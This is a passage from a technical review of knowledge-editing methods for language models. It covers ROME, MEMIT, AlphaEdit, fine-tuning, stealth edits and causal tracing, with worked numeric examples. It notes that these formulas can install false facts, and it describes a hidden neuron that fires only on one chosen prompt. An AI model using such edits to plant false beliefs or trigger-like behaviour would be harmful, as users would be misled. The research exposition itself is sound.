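The change is called rank-one because it is the product of one column of numbers, Λ, and one row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. It can still alter every entry of W, about ten million in GPT-2 XL. ROME spreads the change over the whole matrix rather than finding and correcting a few faulty weights. The pattern of the change gives it a large effect on one key and, ideally, little effect on others.

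### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and outputs two numbers. Let W be the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the layer returns each key unchanged. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first neuron is then more active than the second on ordinary text, so keys like (1, 0) are more common than keys like (0, 1).

The subject's key is k* = (1, 1), and gradient descent has found v* = (1, 3). The layer currently gives (1, 1), so the gap is (0, 2). The calculation goes as follows:

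- C⁻¹k* = (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1)
- (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)
- Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ has rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6)

The new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6). It turns k* into (1, 0.4 + 2.6) = (1, 3), as required. It also turns the common key (1, 0) into (1, 0.4), a shift of 0.4, and the rarer key (0, 1) into (0, 2.6), a shift of 1.6.

A more direct argument gives the same numbers. The second row of W must change by two amounts, a and b, that add up to 2. On ordinary text, this causes a disturbance of 4a² + b². Splitting the change evenly (a = b = 1) gives 5, and putting it all on the rarer neuron (a = 0, b = 2) gives 4. The minimum is 3.2, at a = 0.4 and b = 1.6.

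The edit in this example also slightly changes the output for any other key that overlaps with k*, as weighted by C. ROME keeps these side effects small on average but doesn't remove them.

### Many edits at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to thousands of facts and differs from it in two main ways.

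One is that it no longer insists on an exact match. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the gaps between the desired and current values, MEMIT adds to W

Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective. ROME treats the new fact as a strict constraint, while MEMIT minimises the sum of the squared errors on the old and new keys, so a single formula can compute a whole batch of edits.

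In the two-neuron example, MEMIT's formula adds about (0.22, 0.89) to the second row. The output for k* becomes (1, 2.11), a little more than halfway from (1, 1) to the target. Giving the old keys less weight brings the output closer to the target. If C were a tenth as large, the output would be (1, 2.85), but other outputs would shift more.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, tracing had pointed to the MLP layers in blocks 3 to 8. For each fact, gradient descent finds the vector that the subject's last token should have after block 8. MEMIT then edits the blocks in order, starting with block 3, whose new weights are meant to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target. Changing one block alters the activations in all later ones, so MEMIT runs the model again before editing the next. Block 4 is meant to supply a fifth of the remaining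 difference, block 5 a quarter of what then remains, and so on until block 8 supplies the rest. If every block delivered exactly its share, each would contribute a sixth of the total.

Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J this way in about seven and a half hours, or less than three seconds per edit. They spread the edits over several layers partly because earlier work had found that smaller changes to each weight make an edit more robust.

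### Protecting the old keys

MEMIT balances errors on old keys against errors on new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this tradeoff by restricting the weight change to directions that the old keys do not use.

Let K₀ hold the keys to preserve, again estimated from 100,000 samples based on Wikipedia. A change Δ leaves their values unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0, because then (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. AlphaEdit finds such changes by breaking K₀K₀ᵀ down into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how heavily the preserved keys use it. It then builds a projection matrix P from only the directions whose eigenvalues are close to zero. Multiplying any proposed change by P removes the part that would change the preserved keys' values.

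Suppose all the preserved keys in the two-neuron example lie along the first axis. P then has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so an edit can change only the second column of W. The edited matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) maps k* to (1, 3) and still maps the common key (1, 0) to (1, 0).

AlphaEdit's published formula would make a smaller change because it penalizes the size of the edit. In an example with numbers this small, the penalty would stop the edit at (1, 2). The rows (1, 0) and (0, 3) are the result when the penalty's weight shrinks to zero. When someone edits the same model repeatedly, another term in the formula protects the keys of earlier edits.

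However, the output for the key (0, 1) now shifts by 2, more than under ROME, because the method assumes that nothing worth preserving lies in that direction. If the subject's own key were (1, 0), projection would remove the whole edit.

With real keys, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treated those up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys and others that lie in the same directions.

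### Fine-tuning on one question and answer

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. To change one answer, the editor runs gradient descent directly on the weights, using the prompt and the edit target, until the target becomes very likely. This needs no lookup table. Meng and colleagues compared fine-tuning with ROME on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, adjusting the output matrix of one MLP layer. Fine-tuning made the target more probable than the old answer every time.

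Training on a single example is difficult because the example doesn't show what should stay the same. *In-Context Editing* (2024) points out that the training target is 100% probability on one exact sequence of words, which encourages the model to overfit, sometimes until its text becomes unnatural or repetitive. Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged related facts. GPT-J preferred the right answer for 83% of prompts about similar subjects before editing, 10% after fine-tuning, and 79% after ROME.

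The two-neuron example shows part of the reason. If gradient descent reduces the squared error for k* alone, it changes W in proportion to k*, without using C. W ends with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), the even split that gave a disturbance of 5.

| Method, applied to the example | Second row of the new matrix | Output for k* | Shift for (1, 0) | Shift for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on k* alone | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
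| ROME | (0.4, 2.6) | (1, 3) | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| MEMIT, one layer | (0.22, 1.89) | (1, 2.11) | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| AlphaEdit, no size penalty | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 0 | 2 |

Fine-tuning can do better with a few changes. Meng and colleagues also tried limiting the change to each weight in GPT-2 XL to 0.0005. This still made the target answer more probable in 99% of cases and did much less damage to related facts, but the new answer carried over to rewordings only about half the time. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning edits well when other facts are added to the training data to keep them stable. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor reputation to how earlier studies ran the training, and reports that a standard training pipeline makes it competitive. These results weaken the case that a successful edit requires knowing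 how the model stores a fact.

### A neuron that responds to one prompt

The methods described so far change a matrix that every input passes through. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction that stays inactive unless the model receives a particular prompt. It overwrites one neuron in an MLP layer. The new incoming weights detect the prompt, and the new outgoing weights produce the answer.

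The editor runs the model on the prompt and records the vector that enters the chosen layer at the prompt's last token. This position matters. By then the vector can reflect the whole question, whereas ROME's key reflects only the subject. The editor next picks the neuron whose incoming weights are smallest overall, on the assumption that the model will miss it least, and overwrites those weights so that the neuron computes

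α · (similarity − 1 + θ)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the current vector and the recorded one, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005 and α to 10,000. The original prompt gives 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, and a prompt with a similarity of 0.99 gives −50. The neuron's activation function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the second prompt does not activate the neuron.

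The neuron needs a constant term to supply its threshold, but Llama models lack one. The researchers therefore found a direction in which nearly all of the model's vectors have the same component, and used that component as the constant.

Finally, gradient descent finds outgoing weights for the neuron that make the model produce the whole corrected answer when the neuron is active. A penalty keeps the weight vector small.

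Sutton and colleagues also prove a limit on the rate of false alarms. Suppose one random prompt in 100 activated the detector. Then in one random pair in 10,000, both prompts would activate it. Their vectors would each lie within about six degrees of the recorded vector, and so within about twelve degrees of each other. If fewer than one in 10,000 pairs in a sample of prompts are that close, false alarms must be rarer than one in 100. Vectors in the middle layers tend to be well spread out, so those layers are a good place for the detector.

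The researchers tested 1,000 corrections from each of two collections of factual prompts, one at a time, in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, which has a different design. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same collections activated the detector.

They also put detectors into an extra block added to the model, with one neuron per correction. With 10,000 corrections, Llama gave the right output for 99.8% of the corrected prompts and GPT-J for all of them. Fewer than one in 1,000 other prompts from the same collection set off a detector. The success rates exclude prompts for which gradient descent hadn't found a working output vector. An editor can undo a correction in the extra block by deleting its neuron.

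This method is close to adding an exception to a program so that it gives a set answer to one particular prompt. It corrects the answer without changing whatever produced "Arctic fox". Sutton and colleagues intend each correction to affect only one prompt, and they didn't measure whether it also affects rewordings of that prompt.

### How often these methods work

Most of this research tests edits on two sets of questions, which define success differently. In CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, each edit is meant to replace a true answer with a false one, such as changing the Space Needle's location to Paris. False targets make the test harder because the model initially gives them a low probability. An edit succeeds if the target becomes more probable than the old answer, even if a third answer is more probable than both. The other set, zsRE, has questions with real answers,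 and an edit succeeds only if the target becomes the model's top choice.

The table gives efficacy on the edited prompts, in percent, as reported by the developers of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

| Method | Model | Edits in place | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 1 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
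| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 | 98.9 | 94.5 |

The zsRE column is more relevant to hallucination because those edits put correct answers into the model. Before editing, GPT-2 XL got 22% of the zsRE questions right. A single ROME edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

Independent tests support the AlphaEdit figures, but not for every model. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) measured 99% to 100% efficacy on CounterFact with the three models from the original paper, and 99.8% with the newer Qwen2.5-3B. The method failed on two other small models, with efficacy of 45% for Google's Gemma-2-2B and 49% for Microsoft's Phi-3.

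Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the designs of these models break assumptions behind the edit. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the main vector, which may change the value the edit was meant to add. Phi-3 merges matrices that the other models keep separate. Even before editing, Phi-3 gave "Paris" and "Berlin" almost equal probabilities where one was clearly right, so the measurement may be part of the problem.

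In the audio model, another harder case, Chung and colleagues reached 97–98% efficacy with fine-tuning but only 78–80% by editing one layer in either the sound-processing part or the language model. Editing one layer in each raised efficacy to 95%.

A correction nearly always works on the exact prompt if the model's design suits the method. When a locate-then-edit formula fails, fine-tuning is an alternative. How the edited model answers other prompts and how thousands of edits affect its general abilities are separate questions.

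### What an editor has to supply

Every method here takes the edit target as an input. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use it to find the desired vector, fine-tuning uses it as the training example, and Sutton's detector uses it to set the neuron's outgoing weights. A person therefore has to notice that an answer is wrong and supply the right one. None of the formulas depends on whether the target is true, so they can also be used to install the false statements in CounterFact.

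This holds even when the model has the right information, as Llama did about Greenland. An editor could use the model's correct answer as the target, but someone would still have to know which of its two answers was correct. The target could also be "I don't know", which would require knowing only that the original answer was false.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also need a prompt with a clear subject, because they take the key from the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT for facts that link a subject to an object through a relation, and note that it doesn't cover mathematical knowledge or reasoning about space and time. An invented court case in a long legal brief may have no obvious subject to edit. Fine-tuning and the detector neuron don't need a clear subject, because they work with the whole prompt.

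The editor also needs access to the weights. Someone with only a chat window cannot read and replace activations, run gradient descent through the later blocks or overwrite a matrix.

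## Does tracing find the weights that are responsible?

When ROME edits the layer that causal tracing points to, the model's answer nearly always changes. This doesn't show that tracing has found the weights that store the fact, because edits to other layers and other attention heads have often worked just as well.

### Editing layers that tracing doesn't favour

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared tracing and editing results for each fact. Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and measuring how much of the correct answer's lost probability came back. They then used ROME to replace the answer with a false one, for example changing the Autonomous University of Madrid's location from Spain to Sweden. They made each edit at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and in separate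 trials at eight other layers spread across the model's 28.

Their main measure was how much of the possible rise in the target's probability an edit achieved:

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

An edit that raises "Sweden" from 2% to 99% scores 0.97/0.98, or about 99%.

If traces show which weights store a fact, edits at layer 6 should work best on the facts that trace most strongly to layer 6. Hase and colleagues instead found a slight negative correlation (−0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, where ROME and MEMIT don't normally edit GPT-J, yet the average score for edits at layer 6 was 99%. The choice of which layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the traces raised this to 94.8%.

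This test is less severe than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer the researchers tried except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But they also used MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried other goals besides inserting a false answer. One goal was to make the model's original answer less likely, which is close to what someone would want to do to a model that hallucinates. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. The traces never explained more than a further 3.2%, though much was left to explain. They helped most when the goal was to get the right answer from a prompt with noise added to its subject, which is almost the same task as the tracing experiment and has little practical use.

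Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact because each block adds its output to the same running vector, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can override what several others have added. In the invented example of the Arctic fox, this is like adding 2 points to "Polar" through a part of the model that had nothing to do with the error. They summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still find it puzzling that such edits work, because swapping two layers of a transformer badly damages it, so where information enters should matter.

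The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights. Larger models may behave differently.

### Truthfulness and random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with a broader behaviour. They tested Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model, on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Another language model rated each answer for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score was the product of the two ratings, so Alpaca couldn't score well by giving empty answers.

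They started from an existing steering method called Inference-Time Intervention. It trains a simple classifier, or probe, on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model runs, it adds to each selected head's output a vector based on the average difference between that head's outputs for true and false answers.

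The evidence for localisation looked strong at first. Wang and Veitch compared steering the 16 selected heads with steering 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the selected heads worked much better, and steering the random sets often had no noticeable effect.

However, the steering vectors come from the same measurements used to choose the heads. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its steering vector will be mostly noise, even if some other vector would work well there. A fair comparison needs the best edit at each location. To find it, the researchers trained the model on pairs of answers to make the true one more likely than the false one, allowing changes only through the chosen heads. In each layer, this amounts to a rank-one change to the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, so it is both a weight edit and a form of steering.

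With these better edits, editing only the 16 selected heads worked about as well as applying the same training through all the heads, but so did editing many of the random sets. Wang and Veitch then picked 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. Five of these edits matched the training through all the heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

Each edit went through a single head, but its strength could depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The heads with accurate probes also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model scores answers that someone else has written. These heads may have some special connection with how the model rates statements, but editing them was no better than editing other heads for changing what the model writes.

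### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

A successful edit is evidence that a layer stores a fact only to the extent that the edit would have been less likely to succeed if the layer didn't store it. If one layer in a 28-layer model stores the fact, a layer picked at random has a 3.6% chance of being the right one. If edits succeed 99% of the time at the right layer and 96% of the time at any other, a successful edit at the randomly picked layer raises that chance only to 3.7%.

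The experiment therefore also needs to include edits at other locations. Hase and colleagues list many localisation studies that tested their conclusions by changing the parts they had identified. This shows that those parts can affect the answer, but not that other parts can't. The same applies to the H-Neurons, since other neurons might work equally well.

Editing methods also search for a change that works. ROME, for example, uses gradient descent to find a vector that produces the new answer, so the old answer need not have come from the weights that ROME edits.

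*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets a user trace and edit facts and see which tokens score highest after each block. To find these tokens, it applies the model's final scoring step to the unfinished vector. When GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (for South Africa) became the top token at layer 42 of 48. The researchers then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24, so the model seemed to reach the new answer by a different route from the old one. This is a single example, chosen to demonstrate the software, but it shows how an edit can succeed without simply swapping one stored fact for another.

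### The location changes with the wording

If a fact had one location, different wordings of a question should trace to it. Benz and colleagues tried three prompts about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest trace |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

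The first and third prompts both begin "The Eiffel Tower", so without noise GPT-2 XL produces the same vectors for those three words, whatever follows them. The gap between layers 16 and 20 must therefore come from how the model uses those vectors later, or from the random noise that tracing adds. Either way, the gap doesn't show that the model stores the fact in two places.

Tracing two prompts about the Space Needle pointed to layers 18 and 14. Both prompts contained the word "downtown", and "Seattle" was among the model's top ten tokens by layer 3, probably because the two words often occur together. When the researchers reworded the prompt to put "downtown" much earlier, the trace still pointed to layer 14, but "Seattle" no longer appeared in the top ten that early. So part of the support for a right answer can come from an association that has little to do with the subject.

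The traces did tend to fall in the same broad region of the model. Benz and colleagues present these cases as observations that need proper study, and a handful of prompts is too few to tell how common such differences are.

*Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides larger-scale evidence about individual neurons. Earlier researchers had proposed that a few "knowledge neurons" store each fact. Chen and colleagues searched for these neurons separately for several wordings of each fact, then measured how consistent the results were. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for more than one wording, divided by the number found for at least one. If four wordings lead to 20 different neurons in total and only one appears more than once, the score is 0.05.

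In Llama 3 8B, three search methods all classed the same 77% of facts as inconsistent. These facts had an average score of about 0.03. The cut-off for consistency is somewhat arbitrary, but even the facts above it averaged less than 0.2. The proportion classed as inconsistent was lower in older models, at 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. Small changes in wording could alter the result. For the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor, "has the position of" and "holds the position of" led to different neurons.

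Some of this disagreement could come from unreliable search methods, so the researchers also tried erasing facts by setting the neurons' weights to zero. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, erasing the neurons found using one wording scored 0.34 on that wording, where 1 is complete success, but only 0.04 on the other wordings.

Erasing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%, compared with 5% for the neurons from one wording. For consistent facts, perplexity rose by only 18%. The perplexity figures come from small samples of text, but the contrast is large.

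Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are tied to the question more than to the fact, and that attention helps select which ones the model uses for each question. Someone trying to repair the Greenland error by searching with one prompt may therefore find neurons that matter little when the question is worded differently.

### What tracing does show

Tracing identifies the activations that carry information about a fact during recall. Hase and colleagues argue that finding these is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights will work best. Tracing has still been useful for editing, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

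Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested both kinds of location in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA with eight billion weights and Dream with seven billion. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. Although they are trained differently from ordinary language models, tracing pointed to the same region in both types, the early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token.

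Two other methods ranked the layers by importance in nearly the same order as tracing did. One used gradients to estimate how much each MLP output affected the answer, and the other set groups of MLP outputs to zero. Their rank correlations with tracing were between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The traced region is therefore unlikely to be just an artifact of adding noise and restoring vectors.

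Next, Park and Jo edited four neighbouring layers at a time, moving through each model from start to finish. In LLaDA, the layers with strong traces were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the traces had faded. Park and Jo chose the layers for their remaining experiments by testing them directly.

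The LLaDA result is compatible with the earlier finding about GPT-J. Park and Jo compared layers using averages over many facts, while Hase's team tested whether the trace of a particular fact predicts how well an edit to that fact will work. A method could identify a region of the model that is generally good to edit without helping to locate where to correct one answer.

Tracing was a better guide to which token to edit. In three more diffusion models, edits succeeded 91–96% of the time at the subject's last token and 62–68% at its first. But in one of the three, the strongest trace was at the first token, even though edits still worked best at the last.

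The best location for a change also depends on the method. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B new facts by training small sets of additional weights in its early, middle or late layers. The late layers worked best of the three, although ROME and MEMIT usually edit early or middle layers. Training all the layers worked better still, and the model then correctly answered about 90% of direct and reworded questions.

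Someone editing a model can try several layers and keep the one that gives the best results. They can therefore correct Llama's answer about Greenland's national animal from "Arctic fox" to "Polar bear" without knowing where the model stores that fact.

### Choosing individual neurons

A whole MLP layer may be too large a unit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduced FiNE, a method that selects individual neurons and changes only their outgoing weights. To score a neuron, FiNE multiplies its activation at the end of the prompt by how much its outgoing weights favour the model's current answer. It then takes the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact, and uses gradient descent to find a vector to add to each one's outgoing weights.

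The researchers also ran the method with randomly chosen neurons and ran ROME without its localisation step. The results for Llama 3 8B, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | Edit succeeds | Holds under another name for the subject | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.4 | 74.6 | 41.9 |
| ROME without localisation | 96.1 | 72.6 | 55.7 |
| FiNE | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
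| FiNE with random neurons | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

ROME performed almost as well without localisation and did less damage to other facts about the subject. FiNE, however, benefited from choosing its neurons. The benefit was larger in GPT-J, where editing random neurons instead reduced the success rate from 99.8% to 85.6%.

But good localisation explains only a small part of FiNE's advantage over ROME in the last column, since FiNE with random neurons still kept twice as many other facts unchanged as ROME did. Much of the advantage probably comes from changing fewer weights. In Llama 3 8B, FiNE changed about 80,000 weights, while ROME changed 59 million.

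The neurons FiNE selected were mostly in higher layers than the ones ROME and MEMIT edit, which is further evidence that edits can work in very different locations. When the researchers restricted FiNE to a single layer of Llama 2 7B, edits succeeded at least 99% of the time in each of the five layers they tried, from layer 5 to layer 25. Edits in the later layers carried over better to other names for the subject.

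*Precise Localization of Memories* also examined which words the selected neurons promote. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is an Indian citizen, the top neurons in GPT-J favoured tokens such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "Gujarat". These neurons seem to relate to India in general and probably help produce many other answers. FiNE can find neurons that contribute strongly to an answer, but they aren't necessarily where the model stores that particular fact.

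### Why the weights are hard to read

All these methods give only indirect evidence about weights, from activations or from the effects of an edit. Reading the weights directly is difficult, partly because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for something recognisable, such as "this text is about Greenland". A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but models appear to fit in many more features by using directions that overlap slightly.

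Suppose a model has to represent three features, for Greenland, Scotland and Norway, in a vector of only two numbers. It can point them 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads each feature by measuring how far the vector points in that feature's direction. If only the Greenland feature is active, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 for Greenland but −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, for both Scotland and Norway. A list of the connections between features would therefore include a negative link from Greenland to Scotland, which exists only because the three features share two dimensions.

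Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), of Anthropic, call such links interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained very small networks to copy 100 features through a space of 20 dimensions. In two networks trained from different random starting points, the useful connections were consistently positive, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing networks is therefore one way, in principle, to distinguish useful connections from interference weights.

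In a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many interference weights were as large as useful ones, so researchers can't filter out all interference weights by ignoring the smallest connections. A more reliable test is to remove each connection in turn and check whether the network performs worse. But the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues worry that a full description of a large model may need billions of features.

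The researchers tried some tests that need less computation in the toy networks and found a few promising. They describe all these results as preliminary, and the evidence that real language models have the same problem comes mainly from similar patterns in a one-layer model. If they are right, interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's weights as a whole. It is less of an obstacle to explaining a single response, because researchers can concentrate on the features active in it.

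### Splitting the weights into components

ROME edits a model by adding a rank-one matrix to one of its weight matrices. Parameter decomposition starts from the idea that the original weights may already be a sum of simple components like this, each with its own function. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) sets three requirements for the components: they must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

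This first version took a great deal of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper and more stable, but still applied it only to toy models, slightly larger than before. In this version, each weight matrix becomes a sum

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each component, v determines which pattern in the incoming vector the component responds to, and u determines what it adds to the output. The sum can have more components than W has rows or columns, so the components can represent computations on features in superposition.

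The method tests which components the model needs for an input by removing some of them and checking whether the output changes. This can give the wrong answer if the effects of the removed components cancel. Suppose one component adds 3 points to the score for "Polar" and another takes 3 away. Removing both leaves the score the same, which might suggest that the model uses neither, but removing only one would change the score.

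Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* by searching for the most damaging combination of removals. If the decomposition treats a set of components as unnecessary for some input, the output should stay nearly the same however the search removes them, in whole or in part. The researchers say in their announcement that this step seemed important for finding the components that really produced an output, and that it casts some doubt on results from other methods.

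They applied the method to a small but complete language model with four blocks and 67 million weights. Many components had recognisable roles. For example, two work together to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Components in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, which may be one reason single heads are poor units for localisation. The team also worked out how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets. They then edited some components by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and the edits had the expected effect.

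Two later studies extended the approach to models with 12 blocks. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights, into 442,368 components. The main test was a task that researchers already understood fairly well, in which the model should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The study identified components behind this behaviour and edited one that helps to steer the model away from the repeated name. Some components were less specific than the researchers wanted. For example, they were looking for one that responded to the token after "John", but the one they found responded to the token after any name.

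Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, present a method that finds only the components that process chosen inputs, which can be as few as one prompt, and groups the rest of the model into a single large remainder. In one test, they extracted the part of a four-block model that handles CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, with about 7% of the computation that decomposing the whole model had needed. In a 12-block model, they found components for memorised sequences of text, and could delete the sequences or change their continuations with negligible effects on other inputs.

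That last experiment comes closest to finding and correcting the weights behind one answer, but it involved a memorised passage, and none of these case studies isolated a hallucination. Small models may also be a poor place to look. Calderon's team found that the smaller Gemma 3 models encoded far fewer facts than the larger ones, so when a small model gets a fact wrong, its weights may not contain the correct answer.

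The Greenland question would be a better test, because the same weights produce "Polar bear" after one prompt and "Arctic fox" after another. A targeted decomposition could list the components the model needs for each prompt, and those on only one list would be candidates for the cause of the error. Researchers could then test each candidate by removing it and comparing the effect with that of removing other components of similar size. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many weights as GPT-2 small, so this decomposition would be a much larger project than any described here.

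## Does a corrected answer hold beyond the prompt that was edited?

Someone who changes Llama's answer for Greenland's national animal from "Arctic fox" to "Polar bear" usually wants more than the right answer to one prompt. The model should also give the new answer when the question is reworded, and use it when asked what Greenland's national animal eats. It should still answer "Nuuk" when asked for Greenland's capital. The edit specifies none of this, since it consists of one prompt and one answer.

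### Many models fit one edit

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in terms of identifiability. Data identify a model if only one model fits them. A single edit does not identify a model, because a great many models fit it and give different answers to other prompts.

The argument starts from how an editing method measures its success. Let p be the distribution of text that the edit asks for, and let P be the distribution that the edited model produces. A standard measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

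KL(p ‖ P) = Σ p(x) · log(p(x) / P(x))

The sum runs over all possible texts x and is zero for a perfect fit. A question outside the edit has zero probability under p, so how the model continues it doesn't affect the sum. Two models could both fit the same edit perfectly, yet one might say that Greenland's national animal eats seals and the other that it eats moss.

The two-neuron layer from the earlier worked example behaves the same way. The edit had to turn the key (1, 1) into (1, 3). If the first row of the matrix stays at (1, 0), any second row whose entries add up to 3 will do this. Gradient descent gave a second row of (1, 2), ROME gave (0.4, 2.6) and AlphaEdit gave (0, 3). All three matrices turn the edited key into (1, 3), but they turn the common key (1, 0) into (1, 1), (1, 0.4) and (1, 0) respectively.

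There is no single correct setting of the weights, because even if we specified the model's answer to every possible prompt, many settings would produce those answers. For example, swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the matrices but not the layer's output.

So the model's answers to everything else must depend on something other than the edit. Ye and colleagues attribute them to inductive biases, the preferences built into the original model and the editing method. These biases determine which of all the models that fit the edit is produced. ROME, for example, changes only one layer and disturbs common keys as little as possible.

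The same argument applies to any training on limited data, yet ordinary training produces models that answer many new questions well. Fitting the edit doesn't guarantee anything about other prompts, but the edit may still carry over. That depends on whether the method happens to produce weight changes that also give the intended answers to other prompts.

MEMIT changes the vector at the last token of the subject's name, so an edit could teach the model that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, or just to say "polar bear" whenever Greenland is mentioned. To see which of these the models had learned, Ye and colleagues used EVOKE, a set of edits that replace true facts with false ones. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia. The model then has to complete a sentence about his profession.

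After MEMIT edited three models with seven to nine billion weights, the edit target was more probable than the right answer for 70–75% of these other facts about the same subject, up from 2–6% before editing. For the same kind of fact about a different subject, such as where Max Mosley came from, the share rose only from 10–16% to 18–21%. The edit seems to tie the new answer to the subject's name much more than to the particular fact. However, the test compares only two answers, and a third might be more probable than both.

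Minor technical settings can matter as much as a method's design. MEMIT uses a large step size of 0.5 in its gradient descent, and most later methods copied it. Ye and colleagues found that this step size produces vectors much longer than those the model normally computes, even after a safeguard shortens them. They reduced it to 0.01 and allowed 100 steps instead of 25. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version of MEMIT overfitted less on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints designed to reduce overfitting. Both step sizes fit the edit equally well, so researchers had little reason to question the larger one.

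### Correcting real mistakes

EVOKE and CounterFact use edits that install falsehoods, while many other tests include questions the model could already answer. Before any editing, for instance, Llama 2 7B scored 37% on zsRE and 61% on WikiBio, another common test. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called HalluEditBench to measure how well editing corrects genuine errors.

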